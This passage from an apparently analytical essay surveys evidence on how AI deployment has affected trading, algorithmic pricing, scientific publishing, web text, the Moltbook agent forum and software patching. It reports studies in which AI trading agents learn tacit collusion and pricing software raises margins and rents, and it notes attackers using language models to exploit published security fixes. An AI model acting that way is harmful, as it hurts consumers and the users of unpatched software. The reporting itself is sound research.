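If the pace of progress is limited, work that can be checked quickly should speed up most. Mathematics fits this prediction very well, and protein design fits it partly, because models produce designs quickly but laboratories still have to test them. This limit exists wherever knowledge depends on a physical process that nobody can hurry or simulate. Its size varies by field, and AI systems can reduce it by needing fewer tests.

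AI may also be further ahead in mathematics because proof checkers make it easy to practise, with a reliable reward for each solution. Biology and open-ended research offer much less practice of this kind. The gap between the fields may therefore come partly from a limit on growth. If so, better practice environments would narrow it, even if laboratories remained as slow as they are today.

Institutional delays look more like a lag than a fixed limit. They can last for decades, but they shorten when organisations adapt or new organisations replace old ones, whereas reorganisation can't make cells divide faster. Some delays, such as requiring a human to approve a new medicine, will be permanent because people want them.

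Nothing in this record points to a ceiling on AI progress. The agents at OpenAI doubled their success rate on multi-hour tasks in seven months, and METR found that progress at Anthropic was accelerating. Epoch AI's test found a large gap between the models and human researchers, but people had already done what the models could not, so the world's complexity did not stop the models.

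## Observations of markets, science and software after AI was deployed

METR compared how fast Anthropic improved its models before and after AI began to help. Similar comparisons are possible in markets, scientific publishing and software, where automated systems have run long enough to leave records.

Researchers could measure at least four things in a system where AI has been deployed. Predictability is how much more accurate a good forecast is than a guess of the long-run average. Volatility is how widely prices or activity swing, and variety is how much the texts, products or decisions differ from one another. The fourth is the number of parts that react to each other. These measures can move in different directions. For example, if a shop raises all its prices by 10 percent every evening and reverses the change every morning, its prices are volatile, but a regular customer can forecast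 them.

Few studies measure predictability directly. Researchers also can't observe the same world without AI, so the best studies rely on accidents, such as a service going offline, or compare early adopters with everyone else.

### Trading

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, examines every trade that day in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A large investor had started an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades many times a second and rarely holds anything for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the market's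 volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

According to the regulators' report, the investor's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When the fast traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Prices stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

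Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. They did not start the crash but probably made it worse. Trivedi and colleagues cite the crash as an example of systems that each meet their own objective but together cause harm. People also contributed, since investors were already nervous about Greek government debt and someone had chosen the program's settings. The programs followed fixed rules, so the crash is evidence about fast automatic reactions but provides little evidence about systems that learn.

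Regulators responded by having exchanges pause trading in any share whose price leaves a set band. This made individual crashes easier to contain, but it also gave traders another reaction to predict. On 24 August 2015, the rule triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds that held paused shares.

On ordinary days, fast trading mostly produces very small contests. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. Firms raced to make the same trade in a typical large company's shares about once a minute, and the winner was usually ahead by only 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 percent. The races are a real case of the situation Hutter imagined, in which a tiny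 lead decides who wins.

Fast traders can also reduce how much other investors find out. Brian Weller (2018) measured how much of the news in a company's earnings report had reached the share price before the report came out. Prices contained 9 to 13 percent less of that news for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading. This is probably because algorithms detect informed investors' orders and trade ahead of them, which makes research less profitable. Algorithms still react to public news very quickly, so prices can reflect public information sooner while containing less of the information that takes research to find.

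Trading with language models closely resembles the case of the trader whose rivals buy the same software. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated trading on its answers. They measured the strategy's performance by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary. The ratio fell from about 6.5 in late 2021 to about 1.2 in early 2024, as more investors began using language models. Wider adoption is a plausible cause, but the 6.5 figure covers only one quarter, and markets were unusually turbulent in 2022.

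ChatGPT outages provide a better test because share prices don't cause them. Qiang Cheng and colleagues found that trading volume fell during outages, especially in the shares of companies with recent news. They also found early signs that the shares most affected by outages had more informative prices in the long run. A pension saver who takes the market price as a fair estimate can rely on such a market more easily, but a trader will find its next move harder to predict.

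Learning systems could reverse that benefit. In simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, informed AI traders learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively on what they knew. This raised their profits and made prices less informative. Some held back under the threat of retaliation, and others because they had all learned to be too cautious. No field study has yet established how common either pattern is in real markets.

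### Pricing software

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about fruit flies. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first. This multiplied both prices by about 1.27 each day, until the book cost \$23.7 million. At that rate, a \$100 book passes \$20 million in 52 days. The runaway sales forecasts described earlier had the same cause. Although the prices were absurd, Eisen could easily predict the next day's with a calculator.

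Petrol stations are a more important case. German stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013, and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. In the 2020 version of their study, adoption changed profit margins as follows.

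| Station's situation | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| No local competitor | None that the study could detect |
| At least one local competitor | About 9% higher on average |
| One competitor, and only one of the two adopts | None that the study could detect |
| One competitor, and both adopt | About 28% higher |

The pattern fits weaker competition better than improved judgement of demand, which should also have helped stations without competitors, yet those stations did not gain. Where both stations adopted the software, margins began to rise only about a year later, perhaps because the programs or their users needed time to learn that price cuts weren't profitable. The laboratory markets reached high prices in a similar way. The main weaknesses are that the team inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, so it may have misclassified some stations, and that companies that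 bought the software may have changed other things at the same time.

The study measured margins, not how well anyone could forecast prices. Its findings suggest stations became more responsive to one another, which gives a new competitor more to learn. Drivers can use the public database through phone apps to find the cheapest petrol, but it also lets every station see a rival's price cut almost immediately.

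Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found a similar increase in responsiveness in American rental housing. Rents rose more in booms and fell more in slumps in buildings with pricing software than in similar buildings without it. They estimated that coordination through the software added about \$25 a month to the average rent of an affected flat. The rents were more volatile, but probably easier to predict for someone who knew the state of the local market.

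### Scientific papers

Scientific publishing has changed mostly in volume. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers shared before journal review), received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two, so annual growth rose from about 10 percent to about 40 percent. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. The difference of about 15,600 is a rough guess at how many papers AI added that month, and it is too high if other causes contributed, such as more researchers or more fields adopting preprints.

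The September submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. It still received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. One month is too little to tell whether the cap slowed growth. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that authors can easily get around the cap because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. A team of ten could still submit 20 papers a month by taking turns.

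The number of papers can grow without adding much to learn. A field that receives 1 percent of submissions had about 206 new papers to check in September 2024 and 404 two years later. If most of the additional papers contain little, its researchers have to sort through about twice as many papers to find about the same amount of learnable structure.

Sorting good papers from weak ones has also become harder. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) used word patterns to identify authors who had started writing with language models. These authors went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv than comparable authors, and over 50% more on two other servers. Complex writing went with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without apparent AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Readers had used polished prose as a rough sign of careful work. That sign stopped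 working once anyone could produce such prose with little effort, and Goodhart's money supply measure failed for much the same reason.

The same study found a benefit that partly offsets this. Researchers who used AI tools to search the literature found more varied work, including books and papers with few citations. Output grew most among authors who were not native English speakers, so some of the growth is probably real research that language barriers had held back.

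Even so, the range of subjects scientists study may be narrowing. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, from a period that began decades before language models. Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6 percent smaller, and papers building on the same work engaged with one another 22 percent less. AI methods need a lot of data, so they may draw scientists towards subjects that already have it. Scientists who choose AI may also have already preferred such subjects. The two studies don't contradict each other, because individuals can read more widely while their profession converges on fewer questions.

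### Text on the web

To estimate how much of the web AI has written, researchers have to correct for the errors of AI detectors. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 percent of human text. If the true share of AI pages is p, the share it flags is

$$f = 0.90\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)$$

If a detector flags 5 percent of human text and 90 percent of AI text as AI, a web with no AI text would appear to be 5 percent AI, and a web that is 24 percent AI would appear to be 25.4 percent AI. The error therefore matters most when the true share is small. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the rate of false alarms from pages collected before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. They let the error rates differ by language, type of site and length of text, and used them to correct the estimated AI share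 in 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 24% |
| The most central sites | 11.6% |
| The least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .edu or .gov | About 6% |

Central sites are those that many other well-connected sites link to, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The least central sites include small businesses and personal pages. The two least central of the six groups in the study account for about four-fifths of the total increase. The increase has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then.

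These figures include human text that a model has only edited, and they measure the amount of AI text rather than its variety. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It classified about 35 percent of newly published websites as AI-written or AI-assisted by mid-2025. As the share of AI text rose, websites became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone, but the study found no statistically significant evidence that factual accuracy or stylistic variety fell. The web also changed in other ways over those years, so a correlation over time is weak evidence that AI caused the loss of variety.

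A more uniform web would be easier to predict, but it would be harder for readers to find unusual points of view. In laboratory experiments, variety fell most when AI text replaced human text, but about three-quarters of web pages still show no sign of AI. Readers who keep to well-connected sites also see less AI text.

It has become harder to tell who wrote a text. In October 2026, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put that year's winning story under review because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues mention the dispute as a warning against treating a detector's score as proof. Detectors are AI tools that help people manage uncertainty about authorship, but they are much better at estimating the share of AI-written text across millions of pages than at judging one story.

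### Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. People set up the agents and can watch them interact. Evans and colleagues describe it as an "embryonic" glimpse of a future in which billions of human and artificial minds interact. Judging only by the number of parts, Moltbook should be very hard to model, since more than 180,000 agents wrote about 13.5 million posts and comments in under five months.

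*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 34.1 percent of the messages AI agents wrote on Moltbook in its first three and a half days were exact duplicates. Seven templates, some advertising cryptocurrencies, made up 16.1 percent of all messages. Very few of the other messages closely resembled each other.

The agents also rarely reacted to one another. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days. In 85.6 percent of the discussions, no comment received a reply, and 91.4 percent of the agents whose posts drew comments never returned to the discussion. Of the pairs in which one agent had replied to another, only 3.3 percent had replies in both directions, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. With so few reactions, most of the possible combinations of behaviour never arise.

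The platform's instructions explain much of this behaviour. Agents regularly fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. When the operators changed a step or set a hard limit, the agents' behaviour changed at once, and a redesign in March halved the number of daily posts. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the operators made it a step on the checklist. Someone who had read the checklist could therefore have predicted much of what a hundred thousand agents would do.

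People steered some of the rest, but it is unclear how much. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure this from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and one prompted by a person should post at irregular ones. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours score 0, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours score 1.3. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, Li counts the 15.3 percent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of six widely publicised episodes, including the founding of a religion about crustaceans, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

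A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This suggests that their owners were paying closer attention.

But a program that posts in bursts and then stops also has irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study. Many acted within seconds of their last action, which the researchers took as a sign of automation. Irregular timing can therefore come from a person or a script, so Li's 54.8 percent is not a reliable estimate of human control. Li also found that four accounts with closely coordinated timing had produced 32 percent of all comments. After the platform intervened, their share fell to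 0.5 percent.

Studies of longer periods disagree about whether Moltbook is becoming less varied. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) measured the distance in meaning between texts, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated posts by two Reddit users score about 0.89. In a typical week, one Reddit user's posts were on average 0.79 apart, and one Moltbook agent's were 0.49 apart. The distance between an agent's posts fell by about 0.013 a week during its first four weeks, while Reddit users showed no decline. Agents also became slightly more like one another. The measure is affected by topic and length as well as originality, so it may exaggerate the gap between agents and people. This is less likely to explain why the agents' posts became more alike over time.

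Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, instead found that the platform as a whole grew more diverse over 18 weeks. Posts became more alike within many specialised forums, while the vocabularies of different forums moved apart. Long-term agents did not converge. Newcomers tended to join forums that already matched their style, and those that fitted in stayed active longer. Both sets of results could be right, because a platform can become more varied overall even as each forum becomes more uniform. The studies also used different samples and different ways of measuring meaning, and nobody has yet applied both methods to the same agents.

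People seem to be one source of the remaining variety. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners of agents with more varied output were more likely to judge their agents by originality (69 percent, versus 39 percent of the others). In interviews, they described supplying broad material, such as books that had influenced them, and changing it when the agent became repetitive. The samples are small, and owners who like variety may differ in other ways. The evidence from Moltbook still doesn't support the idea that a large population of agents automatically becomes a rich society. Most of the agents had no persistent memory or goals of their own, so future agents that have both could behave very differently.

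### Software patches and the outages of November 2026

Software has the clearest chain of reactions to AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. The discovery led to urgent calls for updates in October. In November, a security company said it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, another widely used language, and American authorities urged organisations to install the fix.

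Attackers can study a published security fix to work out what the flaw was. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to do this. Once a fix is out, every organisation that uses the software must update before someone attacks, which leaves less time for testing. If each update has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installs 100 a year has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. One that installs 500 has about a 39 percent chance, even if it tests each update just as carefully.

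Several large organisations had failures within a week that month.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage, with no further explanation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
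| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

The aviation fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft also said AI had not caused its outage. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

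Only the NSA outage has a reported connection to AI, though only an indirect one. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after patching that followed the PHP alert. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP work caused limited outages and delays elsewhere.

Coincidence could explain much of the cluster. If large outages happened independently at an average rate of one a week, a week with four or more would occur about once a year. After a few big failures, journalists also report smaller ones, such as trouble signing in to a hotel website. Failed updates were a problem before AI was finding many flaws. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The failure spread widely because many organisations relied on the same supplier, which is a risk with or without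 AI.

AI can help fix software flaws as well as find them, but Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that it is "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. While that gap lasts, defenders have more to respond to and less time to do it. However, the flaws in PHP and Java existed before AI found them, and each fix removes a way for the software to fail. Software could therefore become more predictable, provided that AI helps remove old flaws faster than people and their coding agents add new ones.
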